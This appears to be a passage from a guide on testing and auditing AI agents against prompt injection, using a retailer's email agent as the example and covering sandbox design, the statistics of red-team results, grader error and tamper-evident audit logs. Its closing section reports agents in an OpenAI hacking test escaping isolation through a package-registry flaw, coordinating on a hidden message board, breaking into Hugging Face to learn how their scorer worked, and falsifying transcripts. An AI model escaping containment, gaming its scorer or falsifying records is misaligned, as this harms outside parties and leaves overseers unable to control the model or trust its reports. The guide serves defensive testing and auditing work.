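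| Approved services lead no further | Attack the package registry and other shared services as possible exits | OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a package-registry proxy |
| Invented names lead nowhere outside | Look up every company, domain and package name | Claude attacked a real company with the fictional target's name |
| The prompt describes the environment correctly and states the limits | Compare it with the results of the network check | Models treated real systems as part of the exercise |
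| The intended solution works | Have a person or a script complete the task first | AISI's agents met tasks that seemed impossible |
| Somebody can see and stop a run in progress | Trigger a false alarm and time the response | AISI's general monitoring caught the traffic only afterwards |
| Nothing carries over between runs | Look for leftover accounts, files and messages, including outside the test machines | Agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub |

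In the same article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck states the principle behind the first row, "a model's own judgement is not a containment control." He recommends that test networks block every outgoing connection by default and log each attempt. AISI now plans live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test.

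These checks make some tests less realistic. Testers may underestimate what a model can do if a hacking exercise has no internet access, and domain names that lead nowhere may help the model recognise the test. A developer measuring the limits of a new model has to weigh that loss of realism. The retailer's auditor has an easier choice, because the email agent needs only a mailbox, a database and a courier, and the tester can imitate all three.

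The main danger in the retailer's test is that somebody copies the live configuration and forgets to redirect the email tool. Every successful attack would then send a message to a real person, possibly with a real customer's record in it. Before starting the attacks, the tester should send one harmless email through the copy and confirm that it arrives only in the storage folder. If a strong model is writing the attacks, it should be able to submit text and read the score but have no network access of its own.

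## Estimating the risk in use from test results

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 hostile delivery notes through the copy of the email agent and none of them works. This result supports a much weaker claim than the retailer's hoped-for conclusion that nobody can fool the agent. Even the weaker claim depends on assumptions that a real attacker is likely to violate.

### What a clean test proves

Let *p* be the chance that a hostile note succeeds. Assume for now that it is the same for every note and that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* notes in a row all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

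(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 notes this gives 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so 3/*n* is a good approximation once *n* is above about 30.

The test therefore excludes success rates above about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The true rate may still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, and an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is about 95% for 1,000 attempts at 0.3%. This matches the confidence level because the bound is the rate at which 1,000 notes have only a 5% chance of all failing, whether they come from the tester or an attacker.

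| Clean trials | Highest rate not excluded | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Practically certain |
| 100 | 3.0% | Practically certain |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1% |

The tester needs roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. If each trial costs one cent, the full set costs $3,000, which many retailers could afford. But a person who needs ten seconds to read each reply would take more than 800 hours to score them all, so the tester will probably use an automated grader, which also makes errors.

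The same reasoning works when some attacks succeed. With three successes in 400 attempts, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.75%, and the highest rate the test doesn't rule out is about 1.9%. An attacker who sends 100 notes would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once at the first rate and about an 85% chance at the second.

In these formulas *k* counts hostile attempts, not emails. A mailbox might receive no attacks for a month and then 500 in one night, which can't be predicted by testing the agent. But the retailer can limit *k*. If each seller may attach only ten notes a day, a rate of 0.3% gives one seller a 3% chance of success per day, although a determined fraudster will open more accounts.

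### When the trials are not independent

Suppose the tester wrote ten different notes and ran each one 100 times. If a given wording either always works or never does, the 1,000 runs amount to only ten independent observations, and the highest rate consistent with the results rises from 0.3% to 26%. Most real tests fall between these extremes, because a model's output varies but similar notes tend to exploit the same weakness.

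*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state their statistical assumptions and which quantity they are estimating. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins of error because other questions from that population could have given a different result. Two models can differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider population.

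The report also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one task they answered each question more consistently and their scores varied more between questions. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three question benchmarks, none of which involved attacks, so it is still untested on prompt injection.

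The distinction matters for the email agent because a 1% success rate can describe two different weaknesses. Every note might work one time in a hundred, or one note in a hundred might work every time. If an attacker sends a single randomly chosen note 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second. But in the second case, once an attacker finds a working note, it will work on every customer, and the attacker can sell it. A tester who runs each note only once can't tell these cases apart.

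Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between attack goals directly. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies from goal to goal according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester makes, say, 100 attempts at each goal, fits the curve, and then predicts the share of goals that would fall after *N* attempts:

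share after *N* = 1 − (1 − share after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

In one simulated case, α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success rate of 9% per attempt. Using that average as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ predicts that practically every goal will be achieved within 100 attempts. The beta model predicts about 74% within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000, because some goals are much harder than the average. The simple formula therefore overestimates how quickly repeated attempts succeed when goals differ in difficulty.

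Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the result of 1,000, and report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction. Both are far below the baseline method's 12.04. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who compares attacks by a single attempt may therefore misjudge which is the greater threat.

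### What survives against an adversary

Even a well-fitted model of repeated attacks assumes that the attacker keeps drawing from the same pool of attacks as the tester. Real attackers look for the attack that works best and discard the rest. In CAISI's hijacking test, the old attacks succeeded 11% of the time and the new ones 81%, and no one could have predicted the second rate from a confidence interval around the first. Live use also involves conditions that a test leaves out. Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems don't always perform as expected in use, even after extensive testing before release.

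One confirmed success still proves that the flaw exists, however the tester found the attack. If a note succeeds 7 times in 200, an attacker who obtains it can expect about the same rate while the configuration stays the same. The measured rate is therefore a rough minimum for what a capable attacker can achieve. A test with no successes also gives an upper bound on the likely success rate of further notes from the same source. This bound is useful for checking an update against known attacks, or for estimating the threat from criminals who copy published ones.

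Test results can't put an upper limit on the success rate of an attack nobody has thought of yet. To prevent the worst losses, the retailer should rely on controls such as database permissions, which don't depend on the attacker's wording.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

So far the calculations assume that the tester knows which attacks succeeded. An automated grader can miss a real success or flag a harmless reply. Let *s* be the share of real successes it catches (its sensitivity), *f* the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, and θ the true success rate. The rate it reports is, on average,

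reported rate = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ),

which the tester can rearrange to get the true rate:

θ = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the tester sends 2,000 delivery notes and 20 of them succeed, a true rate of 1%. The grader catches 90% of the successes, so it flags 18. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 1,980 harmless replies, or about 40. The tester would therefore report 58 successes, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The correction gives (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is 1.0%.

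Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled ones, this 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

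The correction works badly when successful attacks are rare, as they are against a decent agent. The tester has to estimate *f* from examples that people have labelled. If the grader wrongly flags 4 of 200 harmless replies, the best estimate of *f* is 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.5% to 5%. In the example above, an *f* of 0.5% would make the corrected rate 2.7%, and an *f* of 3% would make it slightly negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is close to zero.

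For the email agent, it is usually better to have a person read all 58 flagged replies, which takes perhaps an hour and removes the false alarms. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a corrected grader has its greatest advantage over human labelling when the true rate is near one half. The tester can also avoid most of the problem by searching outgoing mail for a planted phone number and using the AI grader only for fraud and other harms that have no such marker.

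Missed successes are harder to deal with because nobody reads the replies that the grader passed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs.

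A clean test proves less when the grader misses successful attacks. If the grader flags nothing in 1,000 trials, the tester can exclude a *flagged* rate above 0.3%. But if the grader catches only 6% of successes, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% / 0.06, or 5%. The graders in that comparison checked for harmful text, not leaked customer records, so the retailer's grader may do much better, but the tester should measure how many successes it catches before reporting a zero.

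*s* and *f* may also change with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges on outputs that people had labelled, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually difficult because it included only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these 6,642 outputs were harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The study is still a good reason to check a grader on outputs from the attack being measured as well as on a standard set.

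Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of an agent's replies as successful attacks, then after 100 attempts at one goal there is an 87% chance that it has flagged at least one, even if the agent can't be fooled. An attack that tries thousands of variations can therefore appear very effective simply because the grader has more chances to make a mistake.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

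*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 without running 300,000 trials. The method uses the fact that one failed attack may have come much closer to succeeding than another. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own models.

The method has four steps, described here for the email agent.

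1. The tester draws perhaps 1,000 hostile notes from one source, such as an automated attack generator.
2. For each note, the tester estimates its elicitation probability, the chance that a single run produces the harmful behaviour. This can mean running the same note many times, or reading the probability of a particular harmful output from the model.
3. The tester converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
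4. The tester fits that line, extends it to the number of notes expected in use, and converts the scores back into probabilities.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst note in 100 succeeds one time in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in 100, or 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent fell from 3 to 2 when the number of notes grew tenfold, so it was multiplied by two thirds. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The forecast success rate is about 4.6% for the worst note in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

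The tester calculates the risk from the whole collection as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the repeated-attempt formula without the assumption that every note is equally dangerous. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single input has a high probability.

The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Forecasts this accurate might be good enough for a retailer to judge whether to worry about one success a year or one a day, but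 not to certify a rate.

The probabilities are hard to get in practice. Most of the experiments read them directly from the model, which many providers don't offer. In a smaller experiment that used only repeated runs, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per request, or 500 where successes were very rare. Testing 1,000 delivery notes this way would take 100,000 to 500,000 runs, which removes much of the saving, although a tester can stop early on notes that show no sign of working.

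The more serious limit for security is that the forecast holds only if the notes in use come from the same source as the notes in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and say that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model. The retailer can use the forecast to estimate what to expect from 100,000 notes by the same generator, but it doesn't cover a fraudster who writes one clever note outside the generator's range.

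### Auditing as a continuous test of a risk limit

A forecast also applies only to the configuration the tester measured, and the email agent's configuration keeps changing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit as a continuing statistical problem. The auditor first turns a desired property into a measurable limit, such as "no more than 1% of hostile test notes succeed", then keeps collecting observations and estimating the risk that the system is breaking the limit. When the evidence is strong enough, the auditor triggers an intervention.

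The choice of limit can decide the result. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared its false positive rates between racial groups and found it biased, while its developer defended it with a different measure of fairness. In the email case, a limit on successes per note and a limit on customers defrauded per month could also give opposite verdicts. Their position paper has no test procedure or results of its own, but it points to sequential statistics for the method.

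Ordinary tests are unsuitable because people look at the results more than once. Suppose the agent meets its limit exactly and the retailer tests it every day on fresh notes, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. After 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the retailer instead reanalyses all the accumulated data each day, false alarms build up more slowly because the checks overlap. But as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis. A false alarm here is a wrong conclusion about the agent's overall success rate, not a live detector flagging a harmless email.

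Sequential methods avoid the problem by treating the test as a bet against the claim that the agent meets its limit. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. After each note, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at the suspected rate, divided by its probability at the limit. If the limit is 1% and the suspected rate is 3%, a successful attack multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and a failed attack multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

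If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is (0.01 × 3) + (0.99 × 0.98), which comes to 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the auditor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake starting at £1 in such a game has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching £20. The auditor can therefore check after every note, for as long as the retailer likes, and raise the alarm at £20 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole period.

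| Successful attacks in the first 100 notes | Stake |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.13 |
| 1 | £0.40 |
| 3 | £3.73 |
| 4 | £11.42 |
| 5 | £34.96 |

The stake may also cross £20 earlier, for instance if three of the first 17 notes succeed. If the true rate is 3%, the alarm typically comes after a little over 200 notes.

A long clean period shrinks the stake to almost nothing, so the stake takes time to recover if the provider then installs a weaker model. Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the initial money among many bets that start at different times, so that some of it is still available when the change comes.

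To conclude that the agent *meets* the limit, the auditor needs a second bet, against the claim that the rate is 1% or higher. If the auditor bets on a rate of 0.1%, about 330 clean notes are enough. A single test of fixed size needs 299, so being free to check the results at any time takes only about 30 more notes in this case.

That calculation requires inputs from a fixed source. A good red-teamer chooses each attack based on earlier results, so the data can't be used to estimate an average failure rate. Zhou and colleagues replace the average with two other claims. The first is that the system performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs, and the auditor can reject this as soon as the evidence allows. The second is that the auditor's own search will eventually find a group on which the system fails. The auditor has to set a budget of trials in advance, and Zhou and colleagues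 prove that no valid method can usefully reject the second claim before that budget is used up.

This was tested on an AI system that extracts social information from medical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditing program that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. The experiments covered only failures affecting at least 5% of inputs, which are much easier to find than a single fraudulent delivery note.

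In the simulations, auditing plans fixed in advance often passed systems that had a weak group, because the plans seldom tested that group. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness.

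## Recording what an agent did so that it can be reconstructed

Test results give the retailer an idea of how often its agent might fail, but they are little help when a customer complains about a particular email. An auditor then has to find out what the agent did that afternoon, which is possible only if the system kept the right records at the time.

### One disputed email

Suppose customer 87 asks about a parcel and receives a reply containing the phone number of customer 4412. The retailer's application log has four entries for the conversation:

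- 14:01, email received
- 14:01, customer database queried, success
- 14:03, customer database queried, success
- 14:05, email sent

Engineers keep logs like this to see whether a service is working and where it broke. For conventional software, such logs are often enough to reconstruct what happened, because an engineer can work out from the code which query must have run. An engineer can't work that out from the agent's code, and running the agent on the same email again may not produce the same reply.

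These entries leave out each query's arguments and the data that came back, so the auditor can't tell whose record the agent opened. Customer 87 may have hidden an instruction in the email, an outside seller may have hidden one in a delivery note, or the model may have confused two customers. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the text the model had read before each query. The 14:03 query may be a harmless retry after a timeout, or a second attempt after a filter blocked the first reply. The entries also don't show whether an employee approved the email before it went out. If the courier's agent asked the retailer's agent for a contact number, the log doesn't include that request.

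An audit trail is meant to fill these gaps. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record, meaning one in which later changes can be detected, that links technical events to decisions such as approvals and waivers. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which model version and prompt were live and who had approved them. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

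Their design tracks a model from training to deployment. Nian and colleagues object that it has no entries for the tool calls, retries and handovers within a single run. The retailer needs both kinds of record, because the auditor has to know which system prompt was live at 14:05 and what the agent did under it.

### Five conditions for a reconstruction

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. Nian and colleagues, whose paper also reports the 617 code findings, try to define it precisely. They start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach and set a condition for each of its five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected.

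| Condition | Main metrics | Question about the disputed email |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each | Which customer's record did each query return? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record; amount of activity in the missing ones | Did a filter block an earlier draft? |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules the record can decide; delay before a violation can be established | Did an employee approve this text? |
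| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions traceable to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain | Did the courier's agent ask for the number? |
| Evidence integrity | Protection level from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record | Could somebody have altered the entries since? |

The metrics come in pairs because one alone can mislead. The log contains all three of the agent's relevant actions, two queries and an email, so its action coverage is 100%. But if reconstructing an action takes five fields (the tool, time, caller, arguments and result) and the log has only the tool and time, its record fidelity is 40%. Similarly, a record that covers nine of ten phases scores 90% whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand, so a second metric, gap burden, counts the missing steps or measures their duration.

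Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of these metrics reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They give no guidance on where to set them, so the retailer can't yet use the definition to decide whether 90% is good enough. They also don't explain how to tell an event that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If the trail contains no approval, the software may have skipped the approval step or failed to log it. Logging the start and end of each phase would help.

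### A rule that more logging can't decide

Suppose the retailer has a rule that the agent may send a phone number only after an employee has approved the exact text of the email. To check this, the auditor needs the approver's name, the time of approval, the approved text, the time of sending and the sent text. The retailer records all of these except the approved text. The trail then contains an approval by Dana, an employee, at 14:04 and the email sent at 14:05. Dana may have approved the text the customer received, or an earlier draft without the number, which the model then rewrote, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule.

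Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable", written ⊥, as a third possible result, and they state the general case as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule π requires, and *S* the steps whose records could supply them. If some field in *F* is absent from the record of every step in *S*, then

π(record) = ⊥.

By definition, deciding the rule requires every field in *F*. The records from the steps in *S* together lack one of those fields, so the auditor cannot decide the rule from them. More entries in the same format would not help, but adding one field with the approved text, or a hash of it, would be enough.

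Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result. It is also slightly too strict, because an approval at 14:07 would have been too late whatever text Dana approved, so the auditor could conclude without seeing the text that the agent broke the rule. The result is still useful, because the retailer can list the fields each rule requires and compare the list with its log format before the agent starts answering customers.

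### Recording actions before they run

The best moment to collect the missing fields is just before a tool runs, when the software around the agent has the model's exact request. As evidence that this is practical, Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program from their own research group that sits between the model and its tools. Aegis reads the arguments of each tool call, applies the organisation's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It writes a signed record in all three cases.

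Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the difference. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The security result is weaker than the timing result because 48 blocked attacks can't rule out a 6% success rate for attackers, even before they adapt to the defence. Aegis's records identify the component that made each call more reliably than they identify the chain of agents behind it.

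The same group tested what an auditor can do when the records are gone, for instance after someone pastes the agents' output into a ticketing system that drops the details. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Anyone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly.

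The method scored much lower in a separate test on damaged records. With all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output at the agent level, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method may be no better than guessing, although the alternatives' near-zero scores suggest that the measure requires more than naming the right agent. Nobody tested the method against an attacker trying to remove the signal. It can't recover a database query or an approval that left no trace in the text, and a retailer that rents its model usually can't control how the model selects words.

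The research group built all of these tools itself, and hasn't yet carried out a complete audit of one system with them.

### Hash chains and signatures

A detailed record is of little use if the person under suspicion can edit it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures. Only two of the earlier approaches they survey offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

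A signed hash chain works like this:

1. The recorder writes entry 1 and computes its hash, *h*₁.
2. It writes entry 2 with *h*₁ inside it and computes the hash of the whole, *h*₂. Entry 3 contains *h*₂, and so on, so each hash depends on everything before it.
3. At intervals, or for every entry, the recorder signs the latest hash with a private key.
4. An auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning, compares them with the stored ones, and checks the signatures with the matching public key.

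If an engineer changes "4412" to "87" in entry 2, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The engineer could hide the change within moments by recomputing every later hash. A hash chain protects the log only if someone else keeps a copy of a later hash that the engineer can't alter, or if the recorder signs the entries with a key that the engineer can't use.

Chaining and signing log entries doesn't prove that the recorder captured every event or that the entries are true. If the agent can also send email through an old connection that bypasses the recorder, the chain will be intact but the log won't include the email. A faulty recorder, or one set up to deceive, can write "approved by Dana" when nobody approved anything, and the signature will then protect a false statement. Signing an old log today also doesn't show that it was unaltered before then.

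### Anchoring the log outside the company

In a dispute with a customer or the courier, the retailer has a motive to alter its own records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log whose contents are regularly fingerprinted, with the fingerprint published so that later changes can be detected. Each entry has fields for the action the model proposed, the rules the software applied, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task.

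The recorder divides the log into groups of, say, 100 entries. It hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, called the Merkle root. With this structure, an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to the group by using only seven other hashes. The recorder then links the groups. If *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of group *t*, the value it publishes is

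*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. It writes *R*ₜ to a public blockchain, without any of the log's contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system detected it.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle groups | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
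| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The plain chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The bottom row matters most in a dispute, because someone who rewrites the log from a certain point on and recomputes all the hashes produces a chain with no internal errors. Only a copy of the original fingerprint kept elsewhere can expose the rewrite.

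Recording an entry this way took a median of 48 microseconds. The 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis include checking rules and a network round trip, so the two figures aren't comparable. Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Entries remain exposed until their group is published, which can take up to 100 seconds at one entry per second.

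Most retailers don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who can agree on a trusted outsider may do better with a timestamping service or a public transparency log. The retailer and the courier could name such a service or log in their contract. The experiments didn't include these alternatives, so the evidence that publishing on a blockchain is better comes from an analysis of who has to trust whom.

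### Losing records under load

The Flight Recorder is not designed to guarantee a complete record. If an entry never reaches it, the group closes without that entry and nothing shows that it is missing. Entries can be lost even without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports tests of the ledger in a system that controls what agents may do. The ledger captured every decision and result when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing at once and 31.32% with eight.

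When each process locked the file and confirmed that the data had reached the disk, no entries were lost in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The ledger's software had also been skipping damaged lines when it read the file, without showing an error message. Jing tested one small program on one Windows computer, and the percentages won't carry over to other systems. But an agent that answers many customers at once can lose entries in the same way, and an auditor can check for this in an afternoon by sending a known number of simultaneous test emails and counting the records.

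During normal operation, the auditor can compare the trail with independent records. If the mail server sent 5,214 messages last week and the trail contains 5,190, then 24 went unrecorded. As a stronger remedy for the future, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to the tools in attested hardware. An outsider could then check that the retailer was running the published recording software and hadn't switched it off.

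### Common formats for traces

Many tools for observing agents use OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records a trace as a set of "spans". Each span describes one operation, such as a database query, with its start, its end and a link to the operation that caused it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, such tools help an operator find faults but depend on the operator being honest, because the operator can change the logs. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is closer to an audit format. It defines agent records in JSON, with a hash chain and optional signatures. The draft has no external anchoring and no way to disclose single entries, and nobody has published an evaluation using it.

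Small differences in formatting can make cryptographic checks fail. If one program writes a refund as 50 and another writes it as 50.0, or if they put the same fields in a different order, the hashes will differ even though the meaning is the same. The Flight Recorder avoids this by using a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

Named fields also make a trail easier to search. In a planted incident, a text search for the rule check that mattered returned 79 lines, of which one was relevant. A search on the proper field returned only that line. However, the researchers wrote the incident and the queries themselves, and they compared the result with plain text logs. An established commercial tool might have come much closer to matching the field search.

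A shared format would help most when several companies each hold part of the record. The model provider knows which version answered, the retailer has the prompt and the query, and the courier knows what its agent asked for. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how such parties could reach a joint verdict when none of them is allowed to see the whole record. For the disputed email, even attaching the same request number to all three companies' entries would help.

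### Full records and private data

The record that would settle the dispute contains customer 87's email, customer 4412's phone number and whatever else the agent read. Data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR forbid companies from keeping more personal data than they need, while the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't offer a worked-out solution.

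The Flight Recorder partly solves the problem of letting auditors read some of an agent's records without exposing the rest. Its permanent log contains hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the full content separately, with a different key for each entry, so an auditor investigating three entries gets three keys. But the software derives these keys from one key for the whole group of entries, so anyone who obtains that key, perhaps through a court order, can read everything in the group.

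The same design complicates deletion. If customer 4412 asks the retailer to erase the phone number, the retailer has to destroy or replace the group key, because it could otherwise derive the key for that entry again. Before doing so, it has to re-encrypt any other entries it wants to keep. It also can't keep the master secret in a form that would regenerate the group key. Even then, the log reveals that the agent queried the database at 14:03. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR.

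They record what the agent proposed to do, but they also leave out the model's reasoning, the text some models produce before they act. That text can contain private data, and providers may forbid customers to log it.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the largest known incident of this kind did have the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents that it had meant to isolate found a way to communicate through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code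 repositories.

OpenAI had relevant records long before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and preserved its storage. The managers in charge of incident response didn't grasp the message board's importance at the time, and the tests resumed on July 7.

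Many of the agents used the same Artifactory login, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent had written what. OpenAI also didn't at first connect the suspicious activity it noticed on July 19 to a break-in that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed three days earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from a conference talk that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

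OpenAI then invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources, about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. From July 8 the agents had written their messages as folder names in Artifactory, the package store, which created a record nobody had planned.

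The researchers established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The records also helped explain why. Many of the agents had received tasks that had been made impossible by mistake. Within hours the group had worked out how to compute the secret codes, or "flags", that counted as proof of success, but the agents believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about. A log of network connections would have revealed the break-in, but not how many agents took part or what their motive was.

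The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript display one command while the machine ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions. All the cases the researchers found were small, but they may not have detected every case. Hashing and signing those transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false commands. The recorder has to capture each command where it runs and keep the record on a machine that the agent can't reach.

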